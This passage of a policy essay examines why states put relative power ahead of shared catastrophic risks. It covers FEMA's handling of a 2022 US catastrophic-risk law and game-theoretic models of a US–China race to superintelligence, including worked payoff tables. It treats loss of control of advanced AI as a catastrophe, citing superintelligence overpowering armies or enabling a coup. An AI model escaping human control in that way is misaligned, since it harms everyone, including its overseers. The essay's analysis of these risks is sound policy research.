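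Lock-in explains why policies persist better than it explains why they change. Washington and Moscow have cut their arsenals by about four-fifths since the early 1980s, but they still rely on the weapons that remain. Walker (2020), who writes about nuclear "embeddedness", wants to make it harder for decision-makers to hide behind vague promises of eventual disarmament.

South Africa is a harder case for the lock-in theory. It built six atomic bombs, then dismantled them around 1990, as the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola. The white government may also not have wanted its successors to inherit the bombs. The programme was small and secret, so few jobs or alliances depended on it. The decision fits the view that states disarm when threats recede, but it also fits a version of lock-in that depends on how much a country has built around a technology rather than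 how long it has had it.

### Missions, budgets and ownership

Rufus Miles, an American civil servant, is known for saying that where you stand depends on where you sit. An air force promotes people who are good at training pilots and buying aircraft. Its officers can sincerely overestimate the damage from a limit on flying, because they know flying best and their careers depend on it. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be cynical or the rival to be very dangerous.

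Some of the earlier cases fit this explanation. The Pentagon cited climate policy when it asked for money for research on heat and storms that it already wanted to do. The Joint Chiefs accepted the test ban on the condition that underground testing expand. But that condition was at least related to their objection, since underground tests replaced much of what the ban took away.

Duck of Minerva's *What to Do About Clausewitz* (2024) makes the broader accusation that, after twenty years of failure in counter-insurgency, security scholars and practitioners moved on to "great-power competition" as if nothing had happened. The shift could reflect an organisation's search for a new mission or a sensible response to China's military strength, which grew greatly in the same years. The timing alone can't separate the two explanations.

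The effect of which agency is responsible for a danger is easier to trace. A danger that concerns everyone but is no agency's main job tends to get little attention, and the United States is a good recent example.

### The 2022 Act

In June 2022 two senators, the Republican Rob Portman and the Democrat Gary Peters, introduced a bill to make the American government assess and prepare for worldwide catastrophes. Two former lawmakers, Carson and Rogers, urged Congress to pass it in a Breaking Defense article they wrote as former senior national security officials. So the idea had some support among people who had worked in the security establishment.

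The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), as it left committee, would have given the president 90 days to set up an interagency committee. His representative would have co-chaired it, and the director of national intelligence would have been a member. A separate report would have covered whether the government could keep running through each kind of catastrophe.

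Congress passed a weaker version that December, inside the annual defence bill. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* makes the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, responsible for coordinating the assessment. They must work with people chosen by the national security adviser, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and many others. The director of national intelligence is not on the list, and Congress dropped the report on keeping the government running. The law explicitly gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports.

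The first assessment, the RAND study, was due by 23 December 2023. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the American Enterprise Institute, noted on 13 November 2024 that it had come out two weeks before (Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*), which makes it about ten months late. The study carries a disclaimer that its results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy.

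Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, mostly because of human activity. Congress had asked for estimates of the total risk over 30 years, but the researchers chose not to focus on probabilities. For nuclear war, the options they list include reducing the number and power of weapons, and "counterforce", which means destroying an enemy's weapons before it can fire them. Doing both is difficult because counterforce usually takes more missiles. A security council would have to settle this kind of conflict between a shared good and relative power, which the list leaves unresolved. For AI, the options include pausing development until safety protocols exist.

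The next assessment is due ten years after the first. That interval is much better suited to supervolcanoes than to AI, since the largest eruptions happen only about once every 15,000 years.

Congress also required a strategy for looking after American civilians in a catastrophe. The planners must assume that power, transport and hospitals are down, that state and local governments hardly function, and that the military is too busy fighting to help. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding it to its plans, and a report to Congress is due within a year of the exercise. But the strategy has no deadline, so the department can put off the strategy, the exercise and the report without missing a deadline.

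Neither the strategy nor the exercise seems to have become public. FEMA lists plans for power cuts, chemical spills, nuclear and biological incidents, and threats to food and agriculture, but apparently none for a global catastrophe. A secret one could exist, because FEMA keeps some of its plans off public systems.

In 2025 FEMA's acting head cancelled the agency's strategic plan, saying that its goals bore "no connection to FEMA accomplishing its mission", according to Reader Supported News' *FEMA Has Canceled Its 4-Year Strategic Plan Ahead of Hurricane Season*. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, warned that staff cuts and poor planning might leave the agency less ready. NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026) describes a government review council's recommendation in May 2026 that states lead the response to disasters, with Washington in support.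 That may work for hurricanes, but the 2022 law requires planners to assume that states can't lead the response to the disasters it covers.

FEMA was an odd choice for the task even before these cuts. Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* describes the agency's role as coordinating and supporting the federal response to disasters, whereas preventing a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic falls to other departments. FEMA (2024) likewise limited its yearly preparedness report to domestic matters. For threats from abroad, it referred readers to the intelligence agencies, whose director Congress had dropped from the list.

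The strategy would not have reduced the United States' relative power, because stockpiling food and rehearsing a blackout take nothing from the armed forces except perhaps a little money, and China would gain nothing. Neither rivalry nor fear of cheating can therefore explain why so little has appeared. Weak ownership can explain it, as can Rendall's point that politicians put off dealing with rare disasters. The case is limited evidence, though, because FEMA is only marginally part of the national security establishment, and agencies often deliver reports to Congress late even on ordinary subjects.

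### Security in whose name?

Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry (2023), in *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*, doubt that the solution is to replace the national account of danger with one about humanity. They credit Sears with raising questions that others in the field had ignored, but they think his answer could further strengthen states that are already powerful.

They ask who gets to speak for humanity. Empires have often used violence in the name of civilisation, and have sometimes regarded the people they ruled as less than fully human. Treating everyone as one endangered species can also hide that some countries cause much more of the danger than others, and that some are much more exposed to it.

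They also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is close and direct, such as an army on the border, and emergency measures can end when it goes away. A risk is the possibility of future harm, and there are always more possibilities, so a government that uses emergency powers against risks may never give up those powers. Their example is a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on technologies that could let a few people destroy civilisation. They think this idea leads to surveillance of the entire planet.

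Sears assumed that the logic of security stays the same whether the aim is to protect a nation or humankind. Hobson and Corry reply that this logic grew out of the Cold War and retains its "us and them" thinking. In practice, a few powerful governments would decide what counts as an emergency, and the result could be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

No state has adopted existential security as a policy, so its critics have no direct case of the harm they fear. But the test ban gives them some support. Kennedy hoped it would also hold back China, which hadn't yet tested a bomb, while the two superpowers had already carried out hundreds of tests. Sears's theory, in which three great powers decide the matter among themselves, would be open to the same suspicion.

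A weaker state may refuse an agreement because it distrusts the people who would run it, even if it agrees that the danger is real and can afford its share of the cost. Whether that distrust is fair depends partly on what the strong states would give up themselves. A ban that lets its sponsors keep their lead deserves more suspicion than one that also opens their laboratories to inspectors.

Hobson and Corry's warning also applies to national security, which states have used to justify much surveillance and emergency power without appealing to humanity. The warning better supports limiting whoever acts in humanity's name than leaving each state to deal with the danger alone.

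### Caution or bias?

The main explanations lead to different expectations, at least on paper.

| Explanation | When officials should accept a loss of power | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational caution | Cheating is easy to detect and the danger is well established | Officials demand much less proof for threats from a rival |
| Macrosecuritisation failure | Rivalry is mild and leaders see the danger as shared | States neglect the danger equally when no rival is involved |
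| Lock-in | The technology is new, or little depends on it | A state gives up an old weapon at the centre of its strategy |
| Organisational interest | Another agency bears the loss, or new money covers it | Officials keep the same views after changing jobs |

The most useful test is probably to compare the standards of proof that security establishments apply to different dangers. In 1985 Caspar Weinberger treated the uncertainty about nuclear winter as a reason not to change American policy. In 2001, according to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. These were different men in different decades, so the contrast only illustrates the test. A proper study, which nobody seems to have published, would compare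 how much evidence one office required over a few years before acting on each kind of danger.

Some officials do change their views after leaving office. In 2007 Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, William Perry and Sam Nunn, who between them had run the State Department, the Pentagon and the Senate's armed services committee, called for a world free of nuclear weapons. Holding office may have biased them earlier, or kept them from speaking out. But the Soviet Union had also collapsed 16 years earlier, and that could have changed the minds of cautious people.

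Another approach would be to check whether officials' predictions came true. The Joint Chiefs overestimated the harm from the test ban, but one bad forecast is weak evidence. A researcher could collect many cases in which political leaders overruled military objections and see how often the predicted harm followed. The sample would be skewed, because leaders are more likely to overrule objections that already look weak, and the predictions go untested when leaders accept the military's advice.

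Much of the necessary evidence is also secret. To judge whether caution was reasonable, a historian needs the intelligence that officials had at the time, and governments usually release it later than the policy papers, if at all. Khrushchev's memoirs provide at least one account of the Soviet side of the test ban. There is no comparable account of why China's leaders turned down the American satellite pledge, or of whether any Chinese general argued for accepting it.

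## Is racing to build advanced AI in a state's own interest?

In many of the earlier cases, other people bore most of the harm when a state put its relative power first. The Pentagon's campaign against Chinese vaccines, for example, put Filipinos at risk rather than Americans. But if a state wins a race to superintelligence and then loses control of what it has built, its own citizens are in as much danger as anyone else. Racing could therefore be a mistake even for a government that cares only about itself.

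*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as capable as the best humans in every kind of mental work. Many researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after. The paper criticises racing, which it defines as a state making decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI before others. A government can spend heavily on AI, or try to keep a general lead in technology, without racing in this sense.

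### Why some people want to race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024. He wrote that superintelligence would give states that have it a decisive military advantage over those that don't, perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. It might, for example, leave an enemy unable to retaliate by finding its missile submarines or stopping all its missiles. In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" (quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman 2024).

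Advocates of racing also distrust the rival. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The American Enterprise Institute replied that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had set out a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). Hunter Ash, another advocate, thinks a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce and says "there is no pause button". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites him as an example of someone who would like to stop but thinks he can't.

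Some advocates of racing doubt that losing control of AI is the main danger. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has money in AI companies, has called Chinese dominance of AI the technology's single greatest risk. Aschenbrenner took loss of control more seriously, but thought a lead would help because a country well ahead of its rivals could pause to work on safety and then negotiate international rules from a strong position. Slowing AI down could also slow safety research, since researchers may need the most capable systems to study or to do some of the research for them.

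Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sum up this view with a set of payoffs. Two states get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and if it describes the situation correctly, appeals to the common good won't help much.

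Amodei, one of the advocates, has since changed his position. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up.

### A model of two states

Many models of the AI race build on *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. More teams and more hostility between them can make a disaster more likely. Less obviously, *Racing to the Precipice* also finds that the danger can rise when teams know more about each other, because a team that knows it is just behind also knows how much caution it has to drop to get ahead.

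In that model a disaster pays every team 0, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains. Between complete enemies, losing safely is worth 0 as well, so a team that expects to lose has nothing further to fear from a disaster. Roussel and colleagues changed this by letting catastrophe be much worse than defeat. Their paper, a preprint from May 2026 that has not had peer review, has two states and four quantities:

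- The capability gap is one state's lead over the other. It affects who is likely to win if both behave the same way.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely keeps 1 − W.
- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states. A catastrophe is worth −C to each, and C can be larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The more there is, the less a lead or a sprint guarantees victory.

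Each state either races or pauses. A racer is more likely to win, but if it does there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a state that paused wins, there is no such risk.

Roussel and colleagues took the 15 per cent from surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often about 5 per cent, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of disasters on that scale at 10 per cent or more. So 15 per cent is a reasonable choice from a wide range, but it is based on opinion, not measurement. The researchers were also asked about AI in general rather than AI that a government had built in a hurry.

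The model has four possible results, depending on the values of the four quantities. An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice.

| Name in the paper | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both states pause |
| Preemption | Both states race, even if both would prefer a joint pause |
| Trust | Both pausing and both racing are stable, so each state's choice depends on what it expects of the other |
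| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

### A simplified example

The example below is a simplified version of the model. The two states are equally strong, so each has an even chance if both race or both pause. A state that races alone wins 80 per cent of the time. The winner takes everything (W = 1), so a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. One state can then expect:

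- If both pause: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- If it races alone: 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.68 − 0.12C
- If it pauses alone: 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.15C = 0.2 − 0.12C
- If both race: 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C = 0.425 − 0.15C

If the rival pauses, racing is better when 0.68 − 0.12C is more than 0.5, that is, when C is below 1.5. If the rival races, racing is better when 0.425 − 0.15C is more than 0.2 − 0.12C, that is, when C is below 7.5.

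If C is below 1.5, racing is best for each state whatever the other does, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If C is between 1.5 and 7.5, each state does best by doing what the other does. If C is above 7.5, pausing is best for each state whatever the other does.

At C = 7.5, a government thinks that catastrophe is 7.5 times as far below a safe defeat as victory is above it. A government may not meet this condition even if the catastrophe is extinction, because its C is close to 0 if it regards defeat as nearly as bad as extinction.

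In the middle range, a state needs some confidence that its rival will pause before it is worth pausing itself. At C = 4, a state that pauses gains 0.3 if the rival pauses too (0.5 instead of 0.2) and loses 0.105 if the rival races (−0.28 instead of −0.175). It should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 26 per cent likely to do the same.

| C | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | How likely the rival must be to pause |
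|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.275 | Racing is always best |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.44 | −0.04 | 0.125 | 73% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.28 | −0.175 | 26% |
| 6 | 0.5 | −0.04 | −0.52 | −0.475 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.5 | −0.28 | −0.76 | −0.775 | Pausing is always best |

A state has less reason to race if defeat is less than total. If the loser keeps 0.3, W is 0.7. When both states pause, each can expect 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. A state that races alone can expect 0.68 − 0.12C + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.74 − 0.12C, so racing against a paused rival is better only if C is below 0.75. When both race, each can expect 0.425 + 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.3 − 0.15C = 0.5525 − 0.15C. A state that pauses alone can expect 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.3 − 0.12C = 0.404 − 0.12C. The difference is 0.1485 − 0.03C, so racing against a rival that races is better only if C is below 4.95.

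An unequal contest can end in Subversion. Suppose the leader would win 80 per cent of the time if both states raced or both paused, and the laggard could raise its own chance to 50 per cent by racing alone. With W again set to 1, a laggard facing a paused leader gets 0.2 by pausing and 0.425 − 0.075C by racing, so it races if C is below 3. A leader facing a racing laggard gets 0.5 − 0.075C by pausing and 0.68 − 0.15C by racing, so it pauses if C is above 2.4. Between 2.4 and 3, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Above 3 both pause, whereas equal states can't be sure of a joint pause until C reaches 7.5.

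*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, offers some support for the idea that laggards take more risks. But people playing a game have much less at stake than governments and no advisers to restrain them.

The model may understate the appeal of a real moratorium. In the model, states that pause still continue, only more carefully, so one eventually wins and, at W = 1, the other loses everything. If the two states could agree that nobody would build superintelligence, and each valued that outcome at 0.7, neither would want to race first at any C, because racing alone is worth at most 0.68. But the model also assumes that pausing removes all the danger. If a careful winner still faced a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing would add only 5 percentage points to the risk, which would weaken the case for pausing.

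### Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust?

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of those who advocate racing and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence could defeat any army, a state that lost control of it would be in mortal danger. The system would also have to improve extremely fast to stay ahead of rivals' systems, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. A rival that understood this would have a strong reason to attack before the project was finished. So each state should prefer mutual restraint to winning, and should race only if it expects the other to.

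They call this a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both states cooperate and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these figures, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do so. That threshold seems low, but it depends on the 10, which is an invented number. If mutual cooperation were worth only 3, with the other payoffs unchanged, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident. Governments may therefore agree that they face a trust dilemma and still not trust each other enough to cooperate.

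Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state that thinks mainly of its own survival would build superintelligence. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes that if it doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds. An agreement that reduced the 20 per cent chance to 5 per cent would reverse the decision, even if the United States cared no more about the rest of the world than before.

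Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by revising the advocates' payoffs. They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because a race would leave less time for safety research and make nuclear war more likely. They also lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but on these figures it still never leaves a state worse off than restraint would, and it leaves the state better off if the rival races.

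Their stronger argument is that a lone racer can lose control too. If this lowers its payoff below 3, the states have a problem of trust. They also argue that a state's choice affects its rival's, because a government is more likely to race if it sees the other side racing. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disagrees with these critics. In its model, players race however large the catastrophe is, because they fear coming second and the shared danger cancels out of their calculations. In the simplified example, a state facing a racing rival has a catastrophe term of 0.15C if it races and 0.12C if it pauses, so most of the danger is there either way. If a lone racer always won, the term would be 0.15C in both cases, and pausing alone would not be worthwhile at any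 value of C. But the danger cancels only if the rival is going to race anyway, because a state that races when its rival would pause creates the danger itself.

Both of these models treat the race as something like a single decision, but governments could change course along the way. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to advance at every moment, and development is safe only up to a threshold that rises as safety research progresses. When the danger is moderate, racing is stable, but so is pacing, in which the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. Faster safety research favours pacing but doesn't by itself rule out a race, even if safety progresses almost as fast as AI can.

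The role of information is less settled. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a summary of recent work, reports that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, but Armstrong and his colleagues found that ignorance could make a race safer. Both can be true because secrecy can keep a laggard from knowing it is close enough to gamble, but also keeps a cautious leader from seeing whether its rival has stopped.

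Researchers at RAND, an American institute with many defence clients, have used both descriptions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) compares strategies under different beliefs about costs and how soon AGI will arrive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds existential risks that build up over time, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. The structure of the game depends on what the modeller assumes about danger and victory, so a government can't settle whether racing is in its interest by choosing the game it prefers.

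### Would winning be decisive?

A lead in AI would probably produce military dominance only under two conditions. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would have to improve in a sudden jump, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because the United States could not dominate a country that can still destroy American cities.

James Fearon contributed an essay to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Nobody can test this claim. Rendall and colleagues compare humans speculating about it to gorillas wondering how humans might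 defeat them, though the comparison assumes that superintelligence would be as far beyond us as its advocates say.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether building superintelligence first would let a state dominate its rivals. They argue that superintelligence might easily defeat a country with today's AI, but not one whose systems are only slightly behind. For example, a state whose AI is at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. It is hard to get that far ahead if a rival can copy or steal the finished system and benefit from research the leader paid for. They report that AI companies' security is generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, and that only the highest level would keep out a determined, well-funded state.

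Better security could stop rivals from stealing the system and erasing the state's lead, but they might then attack the data centres instead. Katzke and Futerman think a state could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals had not noticed what superintelligence could do, didn't know how close the project was, or thought they might win themselves. In the first case, the state has no need to race them. In the second, it would have to hide a project of that size, which would be very difficult. In the third, the race must be close, so the state has no comfortable lead that it could use to work on safety.

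Even a small risk of war could change the result of the simplified example. At C = 1, racing alone is worth 0.56 and pausing together is worth 0.5. If racing alone carried a 4 per cent chance of a war as bad as losing control, it would be worth 0.96 × 0.56 − 0.04, or just under 0.5, and a state that trusted its rival to pause would pause too. Still, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

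Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts that AI matters for national security but argues that dropping safety rules doesn't improve that security. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. These figures come from test scores, which don't measure military strength, and a small gap could widen again if AI began to improve itself. They still count against any plan that depends on a long lead, but they are less reassuring than Abiri suggests because they put the two countries close to parity, where Roussel and colleagues find the temptation to cut corners strongest.

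Abiri also claims that well-designed regulation often helps innovation. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules, and a pause would delay development more than a safety test would. But if he is even partly right, a state gains less speed by abandoning caution than advocates of racing think. If a lone racer in the simplified example won 70 per cent of the time instead of 80, racing would always be best only for C below about 0.9, and pausing would always be best for C above about 2.8.

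A lead would still be useful if the leading country was willing to slow down, but some of the time gained would only replace time lost to the race. Suppose safety researchers need 12 months with each generation of AI, and racing brings the next generation after six. A country with a six-month lead could spend all of it on safety and end up where it would have been without the race. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan relies on the winner treating international safety rules as an important goal after it has won, when the pressure to agree to any would be lowest.

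### Do rivals see the same danger?

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and the same 15 per cent risk, and leave differing beliefs to future work, but such differences could decide the outcome. In the simplified example with C = 10, both states should pause. If state B instead thinks racing carries a 3 per cent risk, it expects 0.8 × (0.97 − 0.03 × 10) = 0.536 from racing alone and 0.5 from pausing, so it races. It would also race against a racing rival. State A still does best by pausing, but it now estimates a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe, which it can reduce only by persuading or threatening B.

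Governments may also agree about the risk but disagree about how bad it would be to lose the race. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. An official who thinks this way isn't necessarily misinformed about AI, and more evidence of danger might not change their decision. A credible promise that the winner would leave the loser alone might have more effect, since it would lower W.

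Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters from scientists, a 2023 poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed that year, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded since. Much of this evidence shows concern about how likely a catastrophe is, which the model fixes at 15 per cent, rather than how bad it would be. The poll also surveyed Americans, and is little evidence of what leaders in Beijing or Washington would give up. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of the letters.

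The critics of racing are a small group. Leonard Dung co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and the Roussel and Rendall papers, and all three papers cite much of the same literature. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement among three independent studies would be. Several advocates of racing have conflicts of interest because they run or invest in AI companies.

A government that can't estimate these quantities might look for measures that would help either way. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States give priority to avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes, rather than to winning the race or restricting the pace of AI. It would do this by making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. If this worked, winning or losing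 the race would matter less. The strategy would do less to prevent a loss of control of AI, which could begin in a country's own laboratories.

### Whose interest?

The models treat each state as one careful person, but companies do much of the AI development. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that firms have reason to use AI systems that nobody has properly checked, because the firm keeps the profit while society bears much of the risk. A company's effective C could then be well below its country's. At a national C of 4, the state in the simplified example would pause if its rival did, but a company that bore only a quarter of the loss would act as if C were 1 and always race. The argument is stronger for lesser disasters than for extinction, because extinction would kill the company's owners too.

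Companies can also influence what governments believe about the rival. Abiri thinks the race story persists because it suits firms that dislike regulation and politicians who like simple stories. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. A self-interested warning can still be true, and Alibaba's announcement shows that at least one large Chinese company has that ambition. But a government should be wary of relying on AI companies to estimate how likely China is to pause, which is the most important number when C is between 1.5 and 7.5.

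Political leaders have their own reasons to take risks. Roussel and colleagues mention that the four-year presidential term can make a short-term gain attractive to a president even when it is bad for the country. A president could take credit for a lead in AI within one term, while the danger from it might emerge under a successor.

The people who controlled a superintelligence might gain much more from victory than their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to overpower foreign armies would also give the company, project leader or officials in charge of it a decisive advantage over everyone else at home, making a coup far more likely to succeed. Suppose an ordinary citizen therefore values a safe national victory at 0.6 instead of 1, but values a safe defeat and a catastrophe as before. For that citizen, racing is always best only if C is below 0.9, and pausing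 is always best if C is above 4.5. For the people in charge, the thresholds would still be 1.5 and 7.5, so at C = 1.2 they would race against a rival that had paused, and the citizen would rather they didn't.

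## How have the United States and China weighed AI leadership against AI safety?

In the race models, a government's choice depends on how bad it thinks losing control of AI would be compared with losing to its rival. Neither Washington nor Beijing has published such a comparison. Their plans, speeches, export rules and votes provide indirect evidence, but nearly all of it is public, and officials can ask for something quite different in private, as the Pentagon did over the Kyoto Protocol.

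### The American preference for speed

In July 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which aimed to make the United States dominant in AI worldwide. It proposed cutting regulation, building data centres faster and enforcing chip export controls more strictly. It also proposed research on how to understand and control AI systems, and government tests of the most advanced models for dangers such as help with making biological weapons. Officials justified the research partly by arguing that armed forces can't rely on unpredictable systems.

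On this reasoning, safety work helps the United States lead, so the country does not have to choose between the two. That is often true of safety research, but a company that holds back a model for six months of tests gives its rivals time to gain ground. The plan included no proposal for such cases, so it comes closest to dismissing the trade-off.

Pete Hegseth was more direct in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy. He told his department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that don't reliably do what people intend. He also wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth acknowledged both dangers and ranked them, so this is a fairly clear case of refusing to give up speed for safety. It is less clear how much danger to the rest of the world he was accepting. His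 ranking seems to have covered both badly aligned supply programs, which mostly endanger the army that uses them, and badly aligned hacking programs, which could do damage anywhere.

Donald Trump called AI "almost completely good" at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything else that would control or stifle it.

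Trump's stated reason was that the technology was bringing prosperity and nobody should destroy its potential. He could have made this economic argument even if China had no AI industry. But relative power also matters to him. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, he has made clear that he doesn't want the United States to share its technological lead with China. Because he admits that AI poses a danger that must be managed, his position is closer to resisting the trade-off between leadership and safety than to dismissing it.

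Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has spoken for the administration on its AI talks with China. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. Caspar Weinberger responded similarly to nuclear winter. Bessent's argument is stronger, because a defender with better AI can find and fix flaws before an attacker exploits them. But it dismisses the trade-off between leadership and safety, since if leading keeps people safe, nobody ever has to give up part of the lead for safety.

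These are the administration's views, and some other American politicians reject them. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, wrote in November that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. (VOA follows the administration in calling AI "super intelligence", or SI.)

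### Selling chips and withholding them

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly to hold back China's military. In December 2025 Trump relaxed the policy by allowing Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, to sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government. The H200 is a second-tier chip, but Bessent said in November 2026 that it was still the best one China could buy under licence. He also said that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to develop their own.

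By allowing these sales, the United States gave up some relative power in exchange for money and calmer trade relations. Trump did not ask China to do anything about AI safety in return, and there is no public sign that his administration has offered to give up any of the American technological lead for a safety agreement. Some supporters of the sales would deny that they were a concession, because they expected Chinese companies to become dependent on American technology.

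The United States tightened the policy again on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department announced new limits that also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The limits took effect on the 19th, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The administration had begun closing loopholes after a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy led Nvidia's chief executive to resign. The timing suggests that officials were worried about espionage and Chinese competition rather than AI safety.

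China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rule. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) give a fuller version of the Chinese objection in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report they led for the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing. Contributors came from Alibaba, Tencent, Chinese state institutes and several foreign universities. The report claims that technology controls have failed to stop AI from spreading, may weaken the countries that impose them, and leave other countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety.

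The claim about willingness to cooperate is plausible, but the claim that controls have failed is hard to reconcile with Beijing's strong objections to them, since China would have little reason to complain if they made no difference. Bessent says Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", which also suggests that the controls matter, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

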